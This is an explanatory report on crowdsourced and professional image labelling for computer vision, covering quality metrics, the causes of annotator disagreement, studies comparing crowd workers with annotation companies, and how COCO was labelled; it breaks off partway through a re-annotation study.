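# Crowdsourced and Professional Image Labelling for Computer Vision: Accuracy, Completeness, Auditing and Correction

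## Who labels images, and how is label quality measured?

Image labelling means recording what a picture shows in a form that a computer can use. Developers in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video, use labelled images in two ways. They train a model on one collection, the training set, adjusting the model until its answers closely match the labels. They then score the model on a separate collection, the test set. A wrong label in the training set gives the model a false example to learn from, while one in the test set can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The same kinds of label are used for both training and testing, as Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues note in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of how researchers collect them.

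### Kinds of label

A category label names one thing for the whole image, such as "violin". Labellers rarely think of the word themselves. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images, the makers searched the web for pictures of each category, then paid workers to confirm that each picture contained it. Confirming a proposed label is much cheaper than describing an image from scratch, but it leaves the rest of the picture unrecorded. For example, a photograph of a violinist beside a piano may be labelled only "violin".

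A tag is also a word attached to the whole image, but one image can have many tags, for objects, materials, colours or style. This makes it hard to tell whether an image's tags are complete. If an image lacks the tag "piano", the labeller may have looked for a piano and found none, or may never have checked.

A bounding box is an upright rectangle drawn around one object, with a category attached. Datasets for object detection need a box around every object of the chosen categories, so a labeller can err by missing an object as well as by misnaming one. Drawing an accurate box costs several times as much as checking one, according to Kovashka and colleagues. For its detection data, the ImageNet team therefore had one worker draw a box, another check it, and a third look for objects that still had none.

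An outline, or segmentation, marks the exact pixels that belong to something. In instance segmentation, each pretzel on a plate gets its own outline. In semantic segmentation, all the pretzel pixels share one label, so the labels don't show how many pretzels there are. Outlines take the most time to make. COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes, has 2.5 million of them.

### Five workforces

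Crowd workers take small paid tasks from an open online marketplace. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in late 2005 and scheduled to close on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the site once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Kauffman relied on it as a full-time job and describes the work as typically underpaid. Requesters, who post the tasks, usually offered cents for a few minutes' work. For *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, Diao and Giunchiglia (2026) paid workers on Prolific, a rival marketplace, £1 to choose category names for 50 images, or two pence an image for a job of about four minutes.

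Requesters seldom meet these workers, so they select them by track record. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues report in *Quality Assured* (2024) that researchers commonly ask for at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% acceptance rate (the share of past work that requesters approved). Requesters usually train workers with a page of instructions and add a qualifying test for harder subjects. To check the work without a supervisor, they hide gold questions (tasks with known answers) in it, have workers grade one another, or give the same image to several people.

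Professional annotators do similar tasks but are employed by an annotation company. In the firms that Rädsch and colleagues describe, they work in shared offices, in small teams under an experienced quality assurance (QA) worker who often trains the team. In internal QA, this worker checks every annotation and corrects it where necessary before the requester receives anything. In external QA, the requester's own experts check the delivered annotations. The requester normally has little say in who does the labelling. In the study by Rädsch and colleagues, the companies assigned their own staff.

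In-house annotators work directly for the people building the dataset, an arrangement that suits small collections. A small in-house group drew the boxes for PASCAL VOC, an early benchmark with 20 categories and about 22,000 images, and one person labelled the 12,000 images in SUN09. More recently, in-house annotators have also been used to correct existing datasets. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) trained its own annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation images and gave them the categories in groups of related meaning, so that easily confused ones appeared side by side.

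Some labellers are unpaid volunteers who are interested in the subject or the project. LabelMe, an early website for outlining objects, recruited volunteers to draw polygons. It did not standardise the names they used or the amount of detail they recorded, so the results were awkward to use for training. Other projects turned labelling into a game. In the ESP game, two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word, without seeing each other's answers. In EyeWire, an online community of players traces neurons in images of the brain.

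Domain experts have formal or recognised knowledge of the subject, as a radiologist does of chest X-rays, but they are scarce and expensive. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation projects, mostly on text. Seven said limited money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

| Workforce | Pay | Selection | Training | Supervision |
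|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Per task, often cents | Open sign-up, then filters on track record | Written instructions, sometimes a test | Checks on finished work |
| Professional annotators | Wage from the company | The company hires and assigns | From the company, often the team's QA worker | QA worker reviews before delivery |
| In-house annotators | Varies with the project | The dataset's makers recruit | Direct, from the makers | Direct, from the makers |
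| Volunteers | None | Their own interest | Usually light | Usually light |
| Domain experts | High cost per hour | Qualifications or reputation | Their profession, plus the labelling rules | Often little, since others treat their labels as correct |

Most crowd workers are paid, just as professional annotators are, so comparisons of "crowdsourced" and "professional" labels mostly compare two ways of organising paid labour, piecework for strangers and employment in a team with a reviewer. These comparisons provide little evidence about amateurs. "Crowdsourced" also covers unpaid volunteers, who differ from marketplace workers in motive and often in knowledge. A result about birders who identify warblers for pleasure need not hold for workers who get two cents for each warbler. Some people also belong to more than one group, such as a radiologist who volunteers.

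### Scoring labels against a reference

To score a labeller, somebody has to compare the labels with a set treated as correct, the reference labels. For a yes-or-no question each comparison has four possible results. A true positive (TP) is a thing the labeller marked and the reference contains. A false positive (FP) is a mark with nothing behind it in the reference. A false negative (FN) is a thing in the reference that the labeller missed, and a true negative (TN) is a correct "no". The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right:

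Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Where each image gets one label from a long list, accuracy is just the share of images whose label matches the reference. It misleads when the thing sought is rare. If 5 images in 100 contain a heron, a labeller who never looks and always answers "no heron" is 95% accurate. Two other measures expose this:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

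Precision is the share of the given labels that are right. Recall is the share of the things needing a label that got one. Suppose an image holds 10 objects and an annotator draws 8 boxes, of which 7 are right. That gives 7 true positives (TP), 1 false positive (FP) and 3 false negatives (FN), so precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. An inspector who checked only the drawn boxes would find the one wrong box but not the three missing objects, which can be found only by searching the image again. Accuracy has no meaning here because it depends on true negatives, and nobody can count the places where the annotator rightly drew no box.

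Outlines need a measure of overlap. Call the annotator's region A and the reference region B, and count pixels:

Dice score = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of pixels the two regions share, and |A ∪ B| is the number that lie in at least one of them. Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, Dice is 160/200 = 0.80 and IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. IoU equals Dice / (2 − Dice), which rises as Dice rises, so both measures rank pairs of outlines in the same order. Dice is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or 1, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which measure each used.

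Scorers also use IoU to decide whether a box counts as correct, accepting it only if its IoU with a reference box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A 100-by-100-pixel box placed 20 pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 0.67. It passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75, where it counts as one false positive and one false negative.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) describes dozens of ways these measures can hide important errors. One is that a high Dice score can hide missed objects, which makes incomplete labels look good. Suppose a scan has one large lesion of 900 pixels and two small ones of 50 each. An annotator who outlines the large lesion perfectly but misses both small ones gets a Dice score of 0.95 over the whole image, while one who finds all three but draws them loosely may get 0.80. Dice should therefore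 be reported with a count of missed objects.

The names of these metrics can also cause confusion. Recall is also called "sensitivity", and precision "positive predictive value". The Dice score has the same formula as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells used "precision" for TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the formula for IoU. Reinke and colleagues found that influential later papers copied this usage. By that definition, the annotator with 7 right marks out of 8 would have a "precision" of 64%.

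### Agreement between annotators

Often no reference exists, and researchers measure how far annotators agree with one another instead. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed at random would still coincide now and then. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

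Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Both call the same 6 abnormal and the same 11 normal, and they disagree on the other 3, so observed agreement (p_o) is 17/20 = 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

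The correction for chance agreement has a larger effect when the label is rare. Suppose two annotators search the same 100 images for herons and each reports 5, but only 2 images are on both lists. They agree on 94 images and would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

Many measures related to kappa define chance differently or, like Krippendorff's alpha, allow any number of annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures and find no settled threshold for a good value. Their more basic objection is that agreement shows that a measurement is repeatable, but not whether it is correct. Annotators who misread an instruction in the same way will agree perfectly. Most of the managers they interviewed still aimed for high agreement, partly because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept the labels.

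### Slips, missing knowledge and ambiguity

Two annotators can disagree about an image for different reasons. One reason is a slip, where an annotator understood the task and could see the answer but clicked the wrong thing because they were tired, rushed or careless.

Another source of error is missing knowledge. Kovashka and colleagues give the example of a violin and a viola, which many careful people cannot tell apart however closely they look. Missing knowledge is also harder to detect than a slip, because people share the same gaps. Five workers who have never heard of a viola will all write "violin", so comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

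The remaining cause is ambiguity, where no single answer is right on the information given. Sometimes the categories are unclear or overlap. Diao and Giunchiglia found four pictures labelled "brown bear" in Open Images, a large public dataset: a live animal, a teddy bear, a cartoon, and what looks like a person in a bear costume. Whether the last three are errors depends on what "brown bear" was supposed to mean. They also found one photograph in ImageNet filed under "musical instrument", "guitar" and "acoustic guitar", all of which are correct. In other cases the image shows too little, as when an instrument lies half in shadow and even a violin maker could not name it. Harvey and colleagues reserve the term "ambiguity" for problems with the categories and call the other cases "impossibility", because better instructions can resolve only the former.

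Feedback or a second look can correct slips, while missing knowledge calls for training or a different workforce. An ambiguous category needs a clearer rule, and an unreadable image may have to be removed from the dataset or keep more than one label. Managers do not always distinguish between these causes. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues on annotation managers who treated every case of low agreement as bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Where the task itself was unclear, this punished annotators for faults in the instructions without correcting those faults.

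Showing the same person the same image again some weeks later would be a cheap way to help separate the causes. A slip will probably not recur, but a label based on a settled belief, right or wrong, will. Hardly anyone does this. Harvey and colleagues quote a count of only 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language research.

Clearer rules reduce disagreement. Diao and Giunchiglia had crowd workers sort images of birds, vehicles and instruments under three sets of instructions. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.912 when workers saw only category names. Arranging the names in a hierarchy raised it to 0.937, and describing each category's visible features, such as a goldfinch's crimson face, raised it to 0.974. Workers who saw only names were paid less per task, which may explain part of the first gain but not the second, since pay was the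 same for the other two versions. The test was small, with 12 fairly distinct categories, and it measured only agreement.

### Why an error rate needs a reference and a rule

An error rate depends on the reference labels as well as the annotator's. In the example of the 10 objects, suppose the labelling rules exclude objects below a certain size, and 2 of the 3 missed objects are that small. The reference shrinks to 8 objects, and recall rises from 70% to 87.5% with the same annotations. Similarly, if the one "wrong" mark is on a real object that the makers of the reference overlooked, precision is 100%.

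Boxes and outlines leave particular room for annotators to disagree. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, list five ways in which two people's labels for the same image can differ: a looser boundary, a different category, a missed object, an extra object, and a choice to merge or split, as when one person boxes a bunch of bananas and another boxes each banana. They distinguish the guideline (the written instructions) from the convention (how annotators interpret them). If the guideline doesn't mention bunches, each annotator decides individually how to box them, and who is marked wrong depends on the scorer's own habit.

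The way ImageNet is labelled can affect how many of its images appear to need more than one label. One relabelling of its validation images, reviewed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), found that about 15% showed things from more than one category and set aside another 6% as ambiguous. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled images from 625 of the 1,000 categories and found that roughly 40% needed several labels. Its annotators were told to name every object that had an ImageNet category, and they saw 20 suggestions from a model for each image. The choice of categories may account for some of the gap. The suggestions probably account for some too, because they prevented omissions, though they may also have biased the annotators towards the model's predictions. The same study found that about 5% of the images had no correct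 label on ImageNet's list, so even a flawless annotator would have mislabelled them if required to choose a category.

Error rates per image and per object are also not comparable. Rädsch and colleagues count an image as having a severe error if the annotator missed or invented at least one object. By that rule, an image with 9 of 10 objects marked is as faulty as one with none marked, and crowded images fail more often than sparse ones even when annotators are equally skilled.

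Reference labels can be no better than the people and tools that produced them. Expert labels, majority votes and a careful second round of annotation are all substitutes for the true labels, which are unknown. If they were known, as Harvey and colleagues note, there would be no need to annotate. Reinke and colleagues advise comparing any score with the variation between human raters. A Dice score of 0.85 is weak if two specialists reach 0.95 with each other, but about as good as can be expected if they reach only 0.84.

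## Do professional annotators beat crowd workers on the same images?

Professional annotators clearly beat crowd workers in a large test on surgical video. Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center asked four annotation companies and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to outline the surgical instruments in the same frames. The professionals made far fewer serious mistakes, drew better outlines and cost less. The results were much closer in an older comparison on everyday photographs, but it combined several crowd workers' votes on each photograph, whereas the surgical test scored each crowd worker's outlines separately.

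### The surgical instrument test

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, took their images from a collection of videos of keyhole bowel surgery. The collection already had high-quality reference outlines. Annotators had to outline each instrument in a frame separately.

The team picked about half of the 234 frames by hand to cover particular conditions, such as instruments that crossed, lay in shadow or were blurred by movement, and drew the rest at random. Difficult frames were therefore probably more common in the test than in ordinary footage. Each of the five providers (the four companies and Mechanical Turk) outlined every frame four times under each of three sets of instructions. In total, 156 professional annotators and 708 crowd workers produced 14,040 outlined images (234 × 4 × 3 × 5). Nobody worked under more than one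 set of instructions.

The team admitted only crowd workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% acceptance rate, well above what researchers commonly require. The task needed no medical knowledge, a requirement that would have raised separate questions about lay crowds. The instructions defined an instrument as a long, rigid object placed inside the patient and moved from outside.

With the shortest instructions, the companies' median Dice score was 0.93 and the crowd's was 0.67. The crowd's scores also varied more, with an interquartile range of 0.67, compared with 0.36 for the companies.

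The team also counted severe errors, meaning annotations with a Dice score of zero because the annotator missed an instrument or outlined something else. The median company made 307 such errors with the shortest instructions, and the crowd made 549.

The gap was much larger in a statistical model that accounted for differences between images, individual annotators and instructions. The odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for a professional as for a crowd worker, with a 95% or similar uncertainty interval of 0.06 to 0.12. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a crowd worker had a 50% chance of a severe error on a frame (odds of 1), a professional would have about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09).

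The odds ratio of one eleventh indicates a much larger gap than the raw counts, which differ by less than a factor of two. The odds ratio is based on whether a frame has at least one severe error, and it compares a typical professional with a typical crowd worker on the same frame. When frames and workers vary a great deal, such a comparison gives a more extreme ratio than the pooled totals do. The raw counts are the better guide to what a requester would find in a delivered batch.

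The gap was smaller once an annotator had found an instrument, with professionals having 1.95 times the crowd workers' odds of outlining it perfectly. Most of the professionals' advantage therefore came from marking the right objects rather than from tracing edges more carefully.

### Example pictures helped, but longer text did not

The 2022 paper mainly aimed to compare instructions. The shortest set had seven slides and 168 words. It defined an instrument, explained how to treat one that was partly hidden, and said that holes in an instrument count as part of it. A longer version, with ten slides and 446 words, added counterexamples such as bandages and metal clips, and rules for uncommon cases such as text superimposed on the video. The longest version, with 16 slides and 961 words, illustrated these rules with marked-up pictures, including pictures of rare cases.

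The longer text made almost no difference. The median change in severe errors across the five providers was a 0.4% increase, though individual providers ranged from a 32% decrease to a 15% increase. The median Dice score did not change.

The pictures reduced severe errors at every provider, by between 14% and 52% compared with the longer text. In the statistical model, the odds of a severe error with the illustrated version were 0.37 times those with the shortest version. The pictures did not significantly improve the outlines of instruments that annotators had found. They seem to have helped by showing people what to mark, and the gains came mainly on the difficult frames.

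Professional annotators still did better than crowd workers when the labelling instructions included pictures. Adding pictures cut severe errors by about 34% at the median company and by 14% on Mechanical Turk. The median Dice score rose more for Mechanical Turk workers, by 20% compared with 1.7% for the companies, but the companies had much less room to improve.

The professionals had expected both pictures and longer text to help. Rädsch and colleagues surveyed staff at five annotation companies and kept 298 answers after discarding careless ones. Respondents named unclear instructions as the leading cause of problems in their work, ahead of poor concentration (50%) and poor images (45%).

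The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the pictures, because the illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the longer text. Every provider also received the three versions in the same order, at least ten days apart. The annotators were new each time, but a company's staff could have heard about the job from colleagues who had done an earlier round. That probably explains little of the improvement, because results did not improve in the second round, and the crowd workers, who share no office, also did better with pictures.

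### Spam and cost

*Quality Assured*, a later paper by Rädsch and colleagues, studies spam, cost and the companies' own checks. Its comparison of professionals with crowd workers probably reuses the annotations from the earlier experiment. The 234 frames, three sets of instructions and 708 crowd workers are the same, and its 25,272 images equal the earlier 14,040 plus the companies' 11,232 images counted again after review. The two papers are therefore best treated as one test of professionals against crowd workers. *Quality Assured* reports 57,648 outlined images in total, but most of those outside this comparison come from an extra round in which only the companies took part.

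The paper defines spam as deliberately poor work submitted to collect the payment. An engineer on the team checked every image for spam, and also considered working time where it was available. For example, a worker who finished in 17 seconds could not have read the instructions and outlined several images properly. None of the companies' images were spam, but about 20% of those from Mechanical Turk were, even though the workers there had near-perfect acceptance rates.

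Spam accounts for only part of the gap in quality. Every company's share of images without severe errors was more than twice the crowd's. If a fifth of the crowd's images were spam, discarding them would raise the crowd's share by a quarter, but it would still be less than 63% of any company's.

These shares are not directly comparable with the counts of 307 and 549, because the two papers define "severe error" differently. The 2022 paper counts individual annotations, while *Quality Assured* counts whole images. Missing two instruments in one frame therefore counts as two severe errors in the 2022 paper but only one in *Quality Assured*.

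The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what Mechanical Turk cost for the same images and number of annotations, and their price included a reviewer's work. Each company delivered more than twice as many clean images as Mechanical Turk, so even the most expensive one cost less than 41% as much per clean image.

That saving depends on what the crowd workers earned. The team followed published advice on fair pay, so a requester who offered the few cents common on the site would have seen a smaller difference, or none. The companies' annotators worked in what the industry calls "best-cost countries", where labour is cheap. Rädsch and colleagues also note that prices vary with the number of images, the type of annotation and the quality required. Confidentiality terms kept them from publishing the actual sums. The range shows that a company can undercut a fairly paid crowd,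 but it can't be used to predict prices for other projects.

### What the companies' own reviewers added

A requester normally sees an annotation company's work only after internal QA. The researchers also obtained a copy that the software company running the annotation tool had exported before review, so they could measure the effect of internal QA.

Review improved the median Dice score very little. With the two fuller sets of instructions, it made no difference at two companies and raised the median by less than 2% at the other two. With the shortest instructions, it did not substantially improve the score at any company.

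The median is a poor way to judge review, however. Most of the images were already good, and repairs to the worst tenth of a batch do not move its median at all. Severe errors are more informative. The paper's supplement gives their rate at each company before and after review:

| Company | Shortest text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
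| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

Reviewers at Companies 1 and 4 removed almost no severe errors, while reviewers with the fuller instructions at Companies 2 and 3 removed between about a sixth and a third of them. Outline quality followed the same pattern. At Company 2, with the longer text, review raised the lower quartile (the value that a quarter of the images fall below) from 0.66 to 0.92 on a score of how closely an annotator's boundary follows the reference boundary. The median stayed at 0.99. Rädsch and colleagues call the effect of internal QA marginal, which is a fair description of Companies 1 and 4 but understates the effect at Companies 2 and 3.

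In one case, at Company 2 with the shortest instructions, review raised the severe error rate from 22% to 28%. The reviewers had the same 168 words of instructions as the annotators, so a reviewer may have misread a rule and changed correct annotations to fit that misreading.

Better instructions reduced severe errors more than review did. At all four companies, annotators whose instructions included pictures but who had no reviewer made fewer severe errors than annotators who had the shortest text instructions and a reviewer. The rates were 10% versus 17% at Company 1 and 9% versus 17% at Company 4. Instructions also take less work, since someone writes them once, while a reviewer has to open every image.

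A requester would find it hard to tell whether a company's review works. Company 1's reviewers changed about one image in three and Company 4's about one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better outlines when annotators had either of the fuller sets of instructions. Its annotators may have made fewer mistakes for reviewers to correct. The researchers found no link between how much review helped and a company's region, size or price.

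The extra round tested which images benefit from review. The companies outlined the instruments in 4,050 frames, this time using only the illustrated instructions. Review was more likely to improve a frame if instruments crossed, were in shadow, were blurred by movement, had smoke over them or were partly hidden by the background. Overexposed instruments, blood, reflections and superimposed text made no significant difference. The researchers suggest training a model to pick out the difficult images for reviewers to focus on. Their analysis counted any rise in score as an improvement, however small, so it shows which images are more likely to improve but not by how much.

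### Weak points in the comparison

The crowd workers used a different drawing tool from the professionals because the companies' tool was not available on Mechanical Turk. The team tested both tools, and none of the annotators had used theirs before, but the results still don't separate the effect of the tool from that of the workforce. A clumsier tool might explain some loose outlines, though it would hardly explain deliberate spam.

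The professionals also got more practice during the job. Each professional outlined 72 images and each crowd worker only four, which reflects how the two kinds of provider normally divide up work. Some of the professionals' advantage may therefore come from having far more time to get used to the tool and the rules. The crowd workers who answered a survey had on average been labelling for more years than the professionals, but the professionals spent more hours a week on it.

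The crowd also worked without most of the checks that requesters normally use. The team set no qualifying test and left spam in the results to measure it. But the companies' lead does not depend on their reviewers, because the 2022 paper compared the annotations before any review.

Each frame had four crowd outlines under each set of instructions, and the researchers scored each outline separately instead of combining them. If a fifth of the outlines were spam, spread randomly across frames, at least three of the four would be genuine for about 82% of frames, so a vote on each pixel could have removed much of the spam. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026), in which more than 100 people outlined objects in murky water, partly supports this idea. Combining their outlines evened out differences in style and effort and recovered many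 barely visible objects, but it did not remove the errors that most of the annotators shared.

Combining several crowd outlines of each frame would have made the crowd even more expensive. At the prices in *Quality Assured*, four crowd outlines of a frame cost 5 to 16 times as much as one company outline.

The experiment also held the companies back because the researchers, to keep the test fair, refused to answer questions about the instructions. In a normal project, a company can ask. *SAM 3* (2025), the paper on Meta's model for finding and outlining objects, describes a much closer arrangement. The research team met its annotation supplier every week, kept a spreadsheet of answers to the supplier's questions, and added new borderline cases to the guidelines as they came up. It also checked the work of the supplier's quality team and passed on common mistakes. According to the paper, this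 feedback reduced repeat errors. Professionals who work this way may do better than those in the surgical test, and so may their reviewers.

The choice of companies favours the professionals. The researchers selected firms with a record of large industrial projects and checked their working conditions, so the result may not hold for an average firm. The companies did not know that they were in an experiment, so they probably made no special effort. Readers cannot hire the companies or test them again, because the researchers could not name them. Nobody can repeat the crowd's half of the test on the same site either, because it has closed permanently (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

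The annotation company understand.ai supplied the annotations for the 2022 paper and paid for part of the research, and Rädsch, the lead author, had worked there. Two people from the same company helped to fund *Quality Assured*. Annotation companies stand to gain if they look better than crowds, but the finding that internal QA adds little goes against their interests, because review is part of what they sell.

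Finally, the test covers only one kind of image and one kind of label. The researchers used a single dataset partly because a series of similar jobs might have revealed the experiment to the companies. The nearest equivalent for everyday scenes is Sama-COCO, in which an annotation company redrew the outlines of objects in the COCO dataset years after crowd workers had first drawn them.

More recent studies compare workforces on other tasks. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowd workers and a language model on text, and found that the experts' labels were best. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), people rated the quality of charts. The data analysis professionals among them agreed with one another slightly more than the other raters did, with an average deviation of 0.42 against 0.49, but they were not employees of annotation companies.

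### Pooled crowd labels on everyday photographs

Crowd workers did much better in a study that combined their answers. *How Reliable are Annotations via Crowdsourcing?* (Nowak and Rüger, 2010) used 99 Flickr photographs and a list of 53 concepts. Annotators had to choose one concept from each group of alternatives, such as "indoor" and "outdoor", while other concepts, such as "plants" or "snow", were optional tags. Eleven research staff at the institute that ran the study labelled all the photographs. The paper calls them experts, but they were closer to in-house annotators than to domain experts.

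Ninety workers on Mechanical Turk supplied nine sets of labels for each photograph. They earned 5 cents a set, or a little over a dollar an hour in the first batch. The researchers rejected 94 sets in which the worker had skipped a compulsory question, but did not check whether the other answers were right. They then took separate majority votes for the crowd and the staff on each concept.

The two majority votes agreed on 92% of the labels. By comparison, a single member of staff agreed with the staff majority on 94% of labels on average, and that figure is slightly generous because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. The kappa values show how much the voting achieved:

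| Agreement (kappa) | Choose-one categories | Optional tags |
|---|---|---|
| Among the staff | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Among the crowd workers | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Between the two majority votes | Above 0.8, except for blurring | 0.84 |

Individual crowd workers disagreed with one another noticeably more than the staff did. Pooling the votes removed most of that noise.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the 53 concepts are absent from any given photograph. For example, none of the 99 photographs showed snow, so everyone agreed on that tag. Easy cases like this raise accuracy, and the study's version of kappa does little to correct for them. It assumes that two people guessing at a yes-or-no tag will agree half the time, however rare the tag is. If 5 images in 100 contain a heron, a labeller who always answers "no heron" would get a kappa of 0.90 against a perfect labeller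 by this method, but a Cohen's kappa of 0. The study is therefore good evidence that pooled crowd labels rarely contradict those of trained staff, but weak evidence that they are equally complete.

The two groups also had different instructions. The staff received a definition of every concept with example photographs, while the crowd workers received four brief rules and no pictures. Season was one of the crowd's weakest categories. The staff had learned to answer "no visual season" when a photograph gave no clue, and Nowak and Rüger suspect that the crowd workers guessed. Example pictures might have prevented the guessing, as they prevented errors in the surgical test.

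Nowak and Rüger also tested whether using the crowd's labels as the reference would change the results of a competition in automatic image labelling. They ranked 74 entries twice, once by the staff majority and once by the crowd majority, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On two measures that score each concept separately, tau was 0.92 and 0.93, close to the average for a single member of staff (0.91 and 0.95). On a third measure, which scores all the labels of a photograph together, tau was 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a single member of staff. Whether the crowd's labels were good enough therefore depended on how the competition scored its entries.

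Nine votes per photograph brought the crowd close to the staff, but the study did not test whether three or five would have been enough. Repeating the labelling is affordable when a set of labels takes two or three minutes and costs 5 cents. It is harder to justify for outlines, because a single crowd annotation in the surgical test already cost more than a professional one.

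## How many objects do annotators miss?

Annotators miss far more objects than they misclassify. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four standard datasets and found that the original labels omitted 11% to 42% of the visible objects. A reviewer also checked the categories of 200 original labels from each dataset and found at most six per dataset that were clearly wrong. Most of the missing objects are small, doubtful, or in places that the labelling rules let annotators skip. Large, clear objects without a label amount to only 2.4% to 7.3% of the number labelled.

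Finding an object that annotators missed requires searching the whole image again. The labelling procedure for COCO, the largest of the four datasets, is designed around such searches.

### How crowd workers labelled COCO

COCO contains 328,000 photographs, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects each. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) chose 91 object categories and included 80 of them in the first release. They split the labelling into three steps for workers on Mechanical Turk, so that nobody had to find, name and outline everything at once.

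The first step established which categories were present in each image. Asking 91 yes-or-no questions per image would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues sorted the categories into 11 groups, such as animals and vehicles. A worker who saw no animals could skip that group. Otherwise, they dragged an icon for each kind of animal they saw onto one example of it. Eight workers did this for every image, and a category counted as present if any one of them marked it. Workers in later steps could reject false marks, but nobody would look again for a category that all eight had missed.

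In the second step, eight workers looked for every example of each category found. They began from the example marked in the first step, which blinked on the screen, and placed a cross on up to ten objects. They could magnify the image, which Lin and colleagues found crucial for small objects.

In the third step, a single worker outlined each object. A thousand outlines took more than 22 hours, or about 80 seconds each, so drawing every outline several times was too expensive. Workers first had to pass a drawing test for each category, and only about one in three passed. Other workers then judged the outlines in batches of 64. Each batch contained four outlines already known to be bad, and a judge had to catch at least three of them. Three judges checked each outline, and if any of them objected, two more checked it. An outline with fewer than four favourable votes out of five was discarded,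 and its object went back into the queue.

COCO had a separate rule for photographs of dense crowds or crates of fruit. Once workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of one category in an image, they painted over the rest as a single region marked "crowd". Scorers ignore these regions, so detections there don't affect a model's score. Under COCO's rules, oranges at the back of a crate that are not individually outlined don't count as annotation errors.

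### Eight crowd workers against one expert

Lin and colleagues tested how thorough the first step was. Seven of them labelled images for comparison with the crowd workers, and the majority vote of the seven served as the reference. The pooled marks of eight crowd workers had higher recall than any single author's. Adding workers after the ninth or tenth helped little.

The reference favoured the authors, since each author's own vote counted towards it. But the test also compared eight people with one, and pooling can only raise recall, because each extra person can add objects but not remove any. Several authors pooled together would probably have beaten a single author too. The test is good evidence for having many people search an image, but it does not show that a crowd worker searches as well as an expert. Pooling also lowers precision, since it keeps everyone's false marks. This was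 acceptable in COCO only because of its later steps.

Lin and colleagues also estimated how often all eight workers would miss the same thing. If each worker has a 50% chance of marking it, the chance that all eight fail is

0.5^8 ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4%.

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that workers' misses are independent, meaning that one worker missing an object doesn't make another more likely to miss it. That is plausible for slips, because one worker's tiredness doesn't make the next worker tired. It is much less plausible when some objects are harder to spot than others, because a hidden or tiny object is hard for everyone.

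Suppose half the objects are easy and half are hard, and each worker has a 90% chance of marking an easy one and a 10% chance of marking a hard one. An average worker still finds half of all the objects. But eight workers together will miss 43% of the hard ones (0.9^8), which is about 22% of all objects and more than 50 times the 0.4% figure. Lin and colleagues restrict their estimate to unambiguous cases that a worker has a better than even chance of marking, so it does not cover the hard objects here.

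They also looked at how recall rose as they added workers, and estimated that eight workers find more than 99% of the categories present. But a category counts as found once workers spot a single object in it, so if they find one orange and workers in the second step overlook five others, the 99% does not change. Lin and colleagues remark that a similar analysis would apply to the second step, but give no figures for it.

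### A second search of four datasets

Penquitt and colleagues counted individual objects. They re-annotated COCO's 5,000 validation images, Pascal VOC, and two collections of street scenes filmed from cars, Cityscapes and KITTI. They bought 5,000 hours of work from a crowdsourcing provider in India for €22,500, or €4.50 an hour.

Like COCO's makers, they divided the job into small tasks, starting with finding the objects. An annotator searched an image for one category at a time and put a point on every example they found. The instructions were to mark anything doubtful, because others would check it later. Three annotators did this in turn, each seeing the earlier points and adding what was missing. One annotator then drew a box around each marked object, and a second checked or corrected it.

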